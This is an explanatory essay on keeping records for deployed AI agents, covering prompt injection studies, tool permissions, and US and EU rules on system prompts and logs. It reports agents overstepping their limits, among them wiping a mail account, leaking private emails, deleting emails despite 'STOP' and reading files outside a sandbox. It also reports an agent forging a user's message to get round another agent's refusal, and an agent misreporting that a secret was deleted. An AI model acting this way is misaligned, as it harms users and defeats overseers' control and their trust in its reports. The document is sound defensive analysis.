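### What a record needs to show drift

Drift can be hard to notice as it happens because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions" (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). A log of every complete request preserves the summaries, reminders and other agents' messages that can influence drift. Such a log would also have revealed the Claude Code changes. It should also identify the model that produced each part of the history. Otherwise, a session that began with GPT-4o mini and ended with Qwen3-235B would look like the work of one agent.

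For the payments agent, the log should mark every invoice with changed bank details, whether or not the agent asked for confirmation. The manufacturer could then compare the rate of skipped confirmations early and late in sessions. It would need about 140 such invoices from each period to distinguish reliably between rates of 2% and 10%. A log of violations alone would not be enough to calculate these rates, because it leaves out the occasions when the agent followed the rule.

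A difference could still come from the invoices, for example if sessions start in the morning and suppliers send their most urgent requests in the afternoon. The manufacturer could check by giving the model the same invoice repeatedly, sometimes with the logged history and sometimes in a fresh context with the same rules. If the model skipped confirmation more often with the history, that would show that something in the history affects the decision.

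To find out what in the history changed the agent's behavior, the manufacturer could restore a rule that a summary had dropped, or replace an earlier unconfirmed payment with a confirmed one, and run the test again. Results from edited histories need some caution, because a misaligned model that could recognize a planted history might stop misbehaving there but continue in a real one, as *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Using the unedited log avoids this problem, provided it contains everything the model originally read.

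## Outside instructions and tool permissions: agents with email and shell access

A log of everything the payments agent read would include emails from strangers, some of whom may want it to do things its owner would not want. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test in early 2026 in which twenty researchers studied how agents with real accounts respond to such people.

The researchers set up six agents on OpenClaw. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to Discord and unrestricted use of a shell, a program that can run almost any command on a computer. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and was in charge of it. The other researchers had no authority over the agent, but they could send it messages and tried to make it misbehave.

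### A mail account wiped on request

One researcher emailed a made-up password to Ash, an agent she did not own, and asked it to keep the secret. She later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, because nobody had finished setting one up, so it looked for alternatives and found that it could reset its whole mail account. After she approved this twice, Ash wiped the mail setup on its machine and reported that the secret was gone. The agent could no longer use email, and its owner had to reinstall the software by hand. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

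A list of Ash's email tools would have correctly shown that Ash could not delete a message with them. But Ash used its shell access to do something far more destructive, for someone who had no authority over it.

Other agents gave away private information. A researcher who claimed to be short of time asked Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine other people's emails. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but handed over the entire email that contained the number, along with a bank account number.

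These cases show that such failures can happen, but the researchers did not try to measure how often. They were looking for failures and gave their agents much more access than a careful deployer would. The agents also resisted some attempts. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that used false administrator tags, and another refused to forge the sender of an email, whatever justification the researcher gave.

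The study didn't vary one setting at a time, so it can't show what caused each failure. To test whether the missing delete tool led Ash to wipe its mail account, the researchers could have repeated the request with agents that had a delete tool and with agents that had neither a delete tool nor a shell.

### Why outside text can act as an instruction

In a prompt injection, someone places text in an email, web page or file, hoping that an agent will treat it as an instruction. Well-written database software prevents a similar attack by sending the command and the data separately. If a customer types a command into the "name" field of a form, the database stores it as a name. A language model has no separate channel for data, so it reads the system prompt, a policy file and a supplier's email as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too, and the model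 gives the system prompt priority only because it was trained to.

*Agents of Chaos* calls prompt injection a structural feature of these agents rather than a fixable bug. This is a good reason not to expect the model alone to stop every attack, although training can make successful attacks much rarer.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would not solve the whole problem either. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which people are deceived or pressured into helping. For example, a supplier's email might claim that the finance team confirmed the new account by phone that morning. The claim contains no instruction, so an agent that never obeys suppliers could still believe it and pay.

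An attacker who succeeds in this way changes the context but leaves the recorded configuration unchanged. In another of the study's tests, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The document was on a website where the researcher could edit it, and he later added rules. Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. A hash of the memory file would have been the same before and after he changed the rules, because the file contained only the link. An investigator would have needed a copy of the page from when Ash read it.

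The agents also had to work out from text who was speaking to them. When a researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. But when he opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash accepted him as the owner, deleted the files that held its memory and character, and gave him administrative access. Ash's instructions identified the owner, but no software compared the account's ID with the owner's before running a privileged command.

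### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

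Participants had an easier task than a real attacker because they could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. But they had to do it in one message, so the competition doesn't measure attacks that build up over a long correspondence.

The tested models date from 2025, and some newer ones do much better. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for Claude Fable 5.1. It includes tests in which the security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks, taken from competitions like this one, in 37 scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts, compared with 0.4% and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and in 24% to 53% against most others.

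These attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic also reports tests with attacks that were developed against earlier Claude models. In the coding and computer use tests, the attacker was an automated system that had practiced on the same scenarios. These are the results for Fable 5.1, with and without additional safeguards against injection:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
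|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen and mouse | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The injection success rate for the same model ranges from 0.1% to 57%, depending on the attacker and the setting. A deployer who records only "injection success rate: 0.1%" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. Few real attackers could practice on the manufacturer's own agent 200 times unnoticed, so the 57% is better read as a stress-test result than as a forecast.

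Vulnerability also differs widely between scenarios. The older attacker never breached nine of the 40 scenarios, although it would almost certainly have breached them all within 200 attempts at each if every attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success. The manufacturer would therefore have to test with its own invoices, because an average over coding tasks could greatly overstate or understate its risk.

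In the coding tests, the model that answered was not always Fable 5.1. When a filter for cybersecurity content blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the answers. The attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. The filter decided which requests each model received and may have passed the more dangerous ones to Opus 4.8, so the difference does not prove that Fable 5.1 is safer. But a record that named only Fable 5.1 would have been wrong about which model gave most of the answers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a replacement for Fable 5.1 on November 9, so these figures are already for an older version.

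Other tests also show that an attack's chance of success depends on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for those that came through tools and outside content. In February, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attackers had succeeded by their 200th attempt.

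An agent can also resist an attack and still fail at its job. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models, including some old and small ones, and found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the more robust, at 8.4%, but it completed only 52.6% of its tasks when the material contained an attack, compared with 75.0% when it didn't. A payments agent with the same weakness could leave genuine invoices unpaid even if it never paid a fraudster.

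In June 2026, after 6,000 attempts to hijack an agent had failed in a public challenge, Willison still advised against deploying an agent anywhere that a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might succeed. 6,000 independent failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.05%. That estimate applies only to attackers as skilled as those who took part.

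### What a permission fixes

A deployer who can't rule out a hijacked model can still use tool permissions to limit what it is able to do, though not which of the permitted actions it chooses. Let $A$ be the set of permitted actions, $\pi(a \mid c)$ the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in context $c$, and $L(a)$ the loss that this action causes. Then the expected loss from one step satisfies

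$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{a \in A} \pi(a \mid c)\,L(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} L(a)$$

The expected loss from an agent's action depends on the model and on everything it has read, including an attacker's email, but the largest possible loss depends only on the agent's permissions and what each action can cost. Suppose a manufacturer's payments agent can either write to the finance team, which costs nothing, or pay up to $5,000. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of triggering the largest payment, the expected loss is $5. If a new kind of attack works every time, the expected loss rises to $5,000, which is the limit for any model the manufacturer uses.

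This is the reasoning behind least privilege, a long-standing principle in computer security. Each program gets only the access its job requires, which limits the harm it can do if something goes wrong.

### A rule in the prompt and a limit in code

In February 2026, an OpenClaw user named Summer Yue asked her agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. Willison (2026) records that the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Over about three minutes, she sent it several messages from her phone, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it.

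According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that the harness had to summarize the conversation, and the summary left out her instruction. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, where no summary was needed. Her explanation is plausible because summaries often omitted such instructions in the tests by Salle and colleagues. A log of the exact requests would show whether the summary omitted hers. It might also show why the agent ignored the later messages, which the missing instruction doesn't explain.

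If Yue had given the agent a read-only login to her email, her emails would have been safe whatever the summary left out, because the mail server would have enforced the login's limits on every request. Her instruction was text in the context, which the agent could lose or disregard.

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, looked for this difference in the code of twelve open-source projects, mostly personal assistants and AI companions. They asked, among other things, what prevents an agent from sending its user an unwanted message.

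| Project | What should keep the agent quiet | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Quiet hours set in advance | Code |
| Miru | Recent activity by the user | Code |
| GAIA | An instruction to end a mistakenly triggered run without notifying the user | Only the model |
| dylan-heartbeat | A special marker that the model must write to stay silent | Code, but it sends anything that lacks the marker |

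The same unwanted message would therefore have different explanations in different projects. In Sentient or Miru, the developer's checks would have missed a situation, while in GAIA the model would have ignored its instructions. In dylan-heartbeat, the software might be working as its developer intended. Users can't tell from the conversation which explanation is right, and neither could an auditor whose only record was "the agent does not disturb the user at night".

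Some limits depend on both a model's judgment and software. In an assistant called Leon, a model judges whether the user's reply to a suggestion counts as a refusal. If the model decides it does, the software makes similar suggestions less often. The software applies this limit reliably, but the model might not count a hesitant "maybe later" as a refusal.

Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so they can show what each project would enforce but not how often GAIA's model follows its instructions. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. One limited her agent to read-only file access after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Her recorded settings would look prudent, but they would not show that she added the limit after the damage.

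The manufacturer could move its own rule from the prompt into code. The payment software would compare the account number on each payment with the one on file for that supplier and hold the payment if they differ. Only someone in finance could change the number on file. This works because software can detect changed bank details by comparing two numbers. Code cannot directly check a rule such as "query anything that looks suspicious", so that rule would still depend on a person's or a model's judgment.

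### The payments agent with three sets of rights

The table compares the levels of permission in a hypothetical case where an attacker has taken complete control of the model through an email. It uses the original setup, in which the payment software rejects any single payment above $5,000 but does not check account numbers.

| Rights | What the hijacked agent can do | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
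| Read-only: search the mailbox, look up orders and show a summary to a clerk | Give the clerk false information | The clerk pays a fraudster after reading the summary |
| Draft-only: also prepare emails and payments, which a clerk must release | Prepare harmful drafts | The clerk releases them without noticing |
| Full: send emails and schedule payments itself | Send anything in the mailbox to anyone, and make any number of payments up to $5,000 each | Confidential emails leave the company for good, and money leaves until someone notices or the account is empty |

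Read-only access removes the direct ways for an agent to send out money or information, but the agent must also have no indirect ways. If it could also open web pages, it might be able to pass information to an outsider through the addresses it requests, and the label "read-only" would be misleading.

With draft-only rights, the result depends on how carefully the clerk reviews each payment. Suppose the agent drafts two fraudulent payments a week and the clerk catches 90% of them. About ten a year would still get through. If the clerk approves everything without checking, all 104 would get through, as they would if the agent had full rights. The software must also send exactly the draft the clerk approved. Otherwise the agent could change the account number between approval and payment.

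In this setup, an agent with full rights could cause losses with no useful upper limit. Even with a ceiling of $5,000 per payment, 200 payments in one night would cost $1 million. A daily cap of $10,000 would reduce that to $10,000, provided that someone checked the account every morning. But neither limit covers email. The agent could write to the manufacturer's customers and tell them to pay their bills into a new account. The money would then leave the customers' accounts without passing through the payment software.

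The three versions could use the same model, system prompt and policy file. A regulator who received only those could not tell which version the manufacturer ran, even though the potential harm differs more between these versions than it would between many pairs of models.

### What a list of permissions leaves out

The list of permissions is probably the most useful part of a configuration record for judging the worst an agent could do, but only if it describes what the agent could actually reach.

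If the manufacturer's record lists "email: read and send" and "shell: enabled", the second entry makes the first nearly meaningless, because a shell command can do almost anything the agent's account on the computer is allowed to do. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Jarvis shared its storage with the software that handled its email. A researcher pointed out that Jarvis could therefore edit the stored emails directly and urged it to change a bank account number. Jarvis declined, saying it would use only the normal email interface. No permission setting prevented the edit, so the outcome depended entirely on the model, and a record of the email interface would have given the false impression that software protected those emails. For an agent with a shell, a useful record would have to list the rights of its account on the computer, the folders it can open and the network addresses it can reach.

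Permitted actions that are harmless individually can also add up to harm. A researcher asked two of the agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each began a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes, until the mail server stopped working. The agents did not warn their owner. Another researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, and it started two background programs with no stopping condition. Receiving email, saving notes and starting programs were all permitted, and it is hard to see which the owner should have banned. Limits on totals, such as storage space or running time, would have worked better.

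An agent can also have more access than its deployer realizes because of faults in other people's systems. In August 2026, Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that was trying to get its user off the waiting list at an Australian gym. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation. It tried canceling the reservation of the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. The user's own record would have shown access to one gym account, but that account could cancel anybody's booking.

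Even an accurate list may not specify for whom the agent may use each tool. In June 2026, Willison described how hackers had taken over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to attach a new email address to them. The bot was rightly given access to the recovery process because its job was to help people recover accounts, but it should not have been able to complete the process for someone who had not shown that the account was theirs. The payments agent's list would have the same gap if it included "may schedule payments" without specifying which suppliers or accounts.

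Some limits outside the main model are themselves models. Anthropic describes Claude Code's "auto mode" as combining a check for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks tool calls it flags as dangerous. With these safeguards in the web browsing test, none of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but one attack on Fable 5 did. A deployer can fairly record auto mode as a safeguard, but it makes a harmful action less likely and does not remove the action from the permitted set the way a read-only login would.

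### A model that worked around its restrictions

The agents in these examples mostly did harm at someone else's request or by accident. Models also sometimes get around a restriction to finish their assigned task. Anthropic disclosed in the September system card that it had found Fable 5.1 doing this in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored from internal use.

In one case, Fable 5.1 was directing a second agent, which refused to carry out a step because the request came from another agent rather than the user. Fable 5.1 started a new agent and gave it the same task in a message written as if from the user. The restriction depended on the second agent's judgment about who was speaking, as did Ash's refusal to obey strangers, and a new conversation under a false name got around both. Software that required the user's own approval before that step would have been harder to get around.

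The disclosure also describes a case where code failed to enforce a restriction. An outside partner found Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, then investigated and found that the older Fable 5 had used the same gap without anyone noticing. Anthropic considers the incident relatively mild, but anyone who relied on an entry such as "sandbox: enabled" would have been wrong about what both models could read.

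The 0.01% figure is hard to apply to other deployments. It is a share of all monitored outputs, most of which probably involved no restriction that blocked a task. The rate among those that did must be higher, but Anthropic does not say by how much. The figure also covers only what the monitoring detected. To estimate the risk for its own agent, a deployer would have to count how often a permission blocks a request and examine what the agent does next. For the payments agent, the most informative log entries might be the refused payments and the few steps after each one.

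### Records that the agent writes

After an attack, the agent's report of what it did may be unreliable. Ash reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox. In most scenarios in the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it, so thousands of harmful actions came with an innocent-looking summary.

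Documents written for auditors have the same weakness if a model writes them from material that outsiders can influence. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested whether text planted in source documents could corrupt the compliance documents that models wrote from them. The attacks succeeded in 89.7% of trials against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks designed to falsify the content worked on GPT-4o in every trial. The source documents were synthetic, and most of the models are old or small, so current rates in real companies may well be lower.

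Suppose the manufacturer asks an agent to go through the mailbox each quarter and report how often the finance team confirmed changed bank details. The agent would read any fraudulent supplier's email there, which could lead it to count a confirmation that never happened. The bank's list of transfers and the finance team's own sent messages would be better evidence, because producing them doesn't require a model to read the supplier's email.

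## Rules that ask for the system prompt: US procurement and the EU code

The bank's list of transfers shows what the payments agent did, regardless of its instructions. Two recent sets of official rules concern the instructions themselves, in the form of the system prompt. In the United States, companies that sell language models to the federal government can offer the system prompt as evidence that a model is politically neutral. In the European Union, many developers of advanced models have agreed to give the system prompt to the regulator and to the people who test the model.

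### The US order and memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

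The order mentions the system prompt only in connection with the second principle. Vendors may show they are open about such judgments through "disclosure of the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". Because of the "or", a vendor could disclose its evaluations and keep its prompt private.

The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) lists what agencies must request whenever they buy a language model: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guides for users, and a way to report bad outputs. The system prompt is on a separate, optional list for agencies that decide they need to know more.

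The optional list covers several layers of prompts: the developer's own "system-level prompts", instructions that the agency can add to them, and prompts added by a vendor that did not develop the model. It also covers the vendor's tests for bias, but the memorandum doesn't require the vendor to run those tests with the disclosed prompt in place, so a model could pass with one prompt and reach the agency with another.

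A footnote in the memorandum suggests that agencies consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features or components, but it is unclear whether a reworded prompt would count. The memorandum does not require version numbers for prompts or new tests after an edit. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

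Individual agencies can ask for more. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) gave the department's contracting officers a standard clause that requires a contractor to provide, at the government's request, "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect the model's behavior. A summary might satisfy that wording. The contractor must also check every year that the system still complies, and give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation.

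That list of changes doesn't include system prompts. Suppose the department used a payments agent like the manufacturer's, and the contractor deleted the sentence about changed bank details. The contractor's duty to notify the department would depend on whether the sentence counted as a "safety policy". The yearly check might also miss a short-lived change, such as the instruction that apparently made Claude Code's work worse, which was in force for only four days in April. Another part of the letter, which requires contractors to keep audit logs, protects the department better.

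The memorandum gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and it lapses on December 11, 2027, unless the budget office decides otherwise. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, has been drafting its own clause, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* gives August 3, 2026, as the deadline for comments on the revised version. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft required contractors to "make commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality, and the June draft requires them to ensure it. The June wording is stricter, but a contractor that resells another company's model may have no contractual right to see the developer's prompt.

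### The EU code

The EU published its voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models on July 10, 2025. Signatories can use the code to show compliance with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the most advanced models. These models might, for example, escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

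*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits its signatories to giving the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. The report includes "a specification of how Signatories intend the model to operate", which covers the model's principles, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. Evaluators also receive the specification, including the prompt, "as appropriate". Signatories publish at most a summary of the report.

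The code refers to "the" system prompt, although a developer may use one model in several products with different prompts. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, gives the example of xAI's Grok 4. Its chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view when a user tried to force a partisan answer, but its API prompt did not. Chan argues that a developer must submit the prompts for all its own products, because the AI Office needs them to judge whether the safeguards fit the risks. This is his interpretation, not an official one. He thinks the code probably does not cover prompts written by a developer's customers, in which case the manufacturer's rule about bank details would not appear in any Model Report.

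The AI Office must also verify that the submitted prompt is the one in use. Chan suggests asking the developer, comparing the submission with prompts that outsiders have extracted from the product, and requesting documents on how the developer prevents unauthorized changes. These checks could expose a careless developer, but unlike a log of the exact request, they don't show what the model received in a particular session.

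The EU code handles changes better than the US rules do. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must update the report before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, a developer must in most cases also send an update at least every six months. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

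Many prompt edits would still go unreported for months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted three updates to Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4 and three to the one for Claude Sonnet 4 about six months after the models' release. An edit that makes replies shorter probably has no bearing on biological weapons, so it wouldn't trigger an update to the report. If the developer reversed the edit within a week, the next report might not mention it.

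Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models by requesting information, demanding access or ordering a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What 287 papers claim

Both sets of rules assume that a system prompt says something useful about a model. In June 2026, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance*, examined whether research supports that assumption. They searched for papers from 2022 to 2025, found 923 records, read 373 papers in full and kept 287 that made a distinct claim about what system prompts achieve. They sorted the claims into eight goals and found support and criticism for each. These are five of them:

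| Goal | Claims that prompts help | Claims that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with stated values | Spelling out values makes unsafe outputs rarer | Models follow built-in values more reliably than ones a user defines |
| Stability | Explicit priorities keep behavior consistent | Effects fade over a conversation and depend on the order of instructions |
| Performance | Detailed prompts raise accuracy on particular tasks | Some studies find no measurable effect |
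| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks | Attackers can often extract the prompt, or write a harmful one |
| Auditability | Documentation lets auditors trace prompts across decisions | Frequent edits make it hard to reconstruct which version was active |

The researchers argue that rules based on disclosure can create a "false sense of control". A regulator reads a prompt as a person would and expects the model to follow it, although the model's response also depends on its training, the conversation and prompts from other companies. A vendor can therefore satisfy the rule with a carefully worded prompt while the model behaves differently, which the researchers call a "compliance illusion". They add that prompts are easy to edit, so officials may start using them for problems that prompts cannot fix.

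McMillan's tests, in which Claude Code often ignored a rule that was always loaded, support part of this argument. The review is weaker evidence. It collects claims without weighing how well each study supports them, and papers with different findings can both be right if they tested different models and tasks. The researchers also did not analyze how the claims changed over time, although models improved greatly between 2022 and 2025.

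The review also does not show that any official has been misled. Neumann and colleagues infer what regulators believe from eight policy documents. To test this more directly, researchers could give procurement officers the prompts of several models, with test results for only some of them, and ask them to estimate how often each model would break a rule. If the officers were confident but wrong when they had only the prompt, that would be good evidence of a false sense of control.

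Some of their criticism of the two instruments also goes too far. They say that the US memorandum leaves prompts out of its section on evaluations because it assumes that reading them is enough. But an agency can request bias tests as well as prompts, so the gap is that the memorandum doesn't link the two. They also say that the EU code has no change logs or triggers for testing a model again after a prompt update, but it has both for the Model Report as a whole, although not for each edit to a prompt.

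The code also asks for evidence about behavior. Developers must report their evaluation results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and must test the model with tools and other software that match what they expect it to have in use. The code suggests repeating a test under different conditions, including with stronger or weaker prompts, as one way to show that the test is sound. After a serious incident, a developer must report the outputs that led to it and the inputs behind them. The code's preamble warns that such information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time anyone notices the incident.

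### Disclosure as evidence of intent

Neumann and colleagues want regulators to treat disclosure of the system prompt as a starting point and to pair it with tests, records of changes and attention to every layer of prompts. There are good reasons to want the prompt as well as the tests.

A prompt is fairly direct evidence of what its author wanted, which is useful under the US order because the order forbids *intentionally* building in partisan judgments. Test results could show that a model leans one way but not whether anyone meant it to. An instruction to favor one party would show that its author meant it to, but attributing that intent to someone requires knowing who wrote the instruction. Nobody could establish who wrote MJ Rathbun's character file, which the agent could edit, but it should be easier to establish for a prompt that a company submits under its own name.

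Disclosure also gives evaluators a standard to test against. If the manufacturer's prompt requires confirmation of changed bank details, an evaluator knows to send invoices with new account numbers and to count unconfirmed payments as failures. Chan similarly argues that developers can use a stated intention to recognize when something has gone wrong. He cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update that conflicted with the company's published description of how its models should behave.

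Finally, reading prompts can catch some bad instructions, but a clean prompt proves much less than a bad one. Suppose that 10% of vendors deliberately slant their models, and that 30% of those do it in the prompt while the rest do it through training. An agency that finds a slanted instruction has caught a violation. If the prompt is clean, the chance that the model is slanted falls only a little:

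$$P(\text{slanted} \mid \text{clean prompt}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90} \approx 7.2\%$$

These numbers are invented, and a disclosure rule could change them. If vendors expect agencies to read their prompts, those who want to slant a model have a reason to do it entirely through training. A clean prompt would then leave the chance that the model is slanted at 10%, and only tests of the model's outputs could reduce it.

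### Rules that require logs

The AI Act's record-keeping rules concern what a system does. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months.

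These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation came into force on July 27. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply.

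Those standards matter because Article 12 specifies little about what a log must contain. Its only minimum list is for remote biometric identification, and it includes the people who checked the results. For other systems, a provider might argue that an entry with the time, amount and recipient of a payment is enough. That entry would show that the payment happened, but not which email, prompt or model version led to it. Six months is also a short time to keep logs for an investigation, whereas the EU code requires developers to keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years.

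The table compares what each set of rules contributes to the questions an investigator might ask.

| Rules | What ran? | What will it probably do? | What can't it do? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and memorandum | Little help, since they require no weight hash or prompt version | Bias tests, if the agency requests them | Little help, although an agency can ask about output filters | The vendor's prompt shows its intent, if the agency gets to see it |
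| EU code | Dated and numbered reports, but not every prompt edit | Evaluation results | A description of safeguards, which may include hard limits | The developer must explain how it decided to release the model |
| AI Act logging articles | Only if the provider logs the configuration | Failure rates, if the logs include the circumstances of each case | Nothing, since a log blocks no action | Named reviewers, for remote biometric identification only |

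System prompts and logs are most useful together. An investigator who finds unconfirmed payments in a log learns much more from them if the prompt in force at the time required confirmation.

None of these rules would have given an investigator much information about the manufacturer's $4,200 payment to a fraudster. The US rules apply to what the federal government buys, and the EU code binds the developer of the model. The European Commission confirms that agents can be subject to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's examples of stand-alone high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. From December 2027, an agent that screened the manufacturer's job applicants would probably need logs, but one that pays its suppliers probably would not, even though it could cause a large financial loss.

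## Fuller records of a deployed agent: proposals from 2026

The manufacturer can keep better records of its payments agent than the law requires, and several proposals from 2026 describe what those records could contain. In a working draft, Hsu and colleagues suggest that financial institutions write an "Agent Reliability Profile" for each agent they deploy. A Profile contains a claim that the agent stays within stated bounds, the evidence for that claim, and the conditions under which the claim lapses.

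### What a Profile contains

A Profile covers a deployment, meaning one configuration that one organization runs for one purpose. A vendor's test results for the same product can support a Profile but can't replace it. The table lists what identifies a deployment, with entries the manufacturer might write.

| Part of the identity | Possible entry for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Model and version | `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` |
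| Harness and its policy settings | Harness version, system prompt, policy file |
| Tools | Mailbox search, order lookup, email, payments, and anything that connected tool servers offer |
| Credentials and roles | A mailbox login, and a payment login with a ceiling of $5,000 per payment |
| Operating environment | The company's own server, and the provider that hosts the model |
| Accountable owner | The head of finance |
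| Time in force | From 9:00 on April 20 |

For agents that work together, the Profile also records which agent may delegate what to which others, and how credentials pass between them.

Hsu and colleagues write the scope of the claim as

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

Here $D$ is the deployment and $T$ is its level of autonomy, from T0 (the agent can't act) to T4 (the agent acts without approval, inside limits that software enforces). $O$ is the setting in which the agent should work, such as invoices from existing suppliers. $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the types of action it may and may not take, and $C$ is the set of controls around it. The payments agent would probably be at T3, where an agent handles the whole task but asks a person for help when it is uncertain or when a defined trigger occurs, such as a change of bank details. The main risk at T3 lies in that handoff, which the agent skipped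 when it paid the fraudster.

Each part of the scope implies a test that the deployment could fail. The claim about actions is false if the agent's login permits actions outside $A^+$, and the claim about controls is false if the running system lacks a control that the documents describe. Testers also try the agent with routine and difficult tasks, requests outside its job, contradictory instructions, hostile text in outside material, broken tools and slow replies from people. They report task success, consistency, rule compliance, attempts at forbidden actions and recovery from errors separately, because a combined score could hide a serious failure. Some requirements are "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that the agent must meet however good its other results are. The manufacturer could set a floor of no unconfirmed payments to changed accounts.

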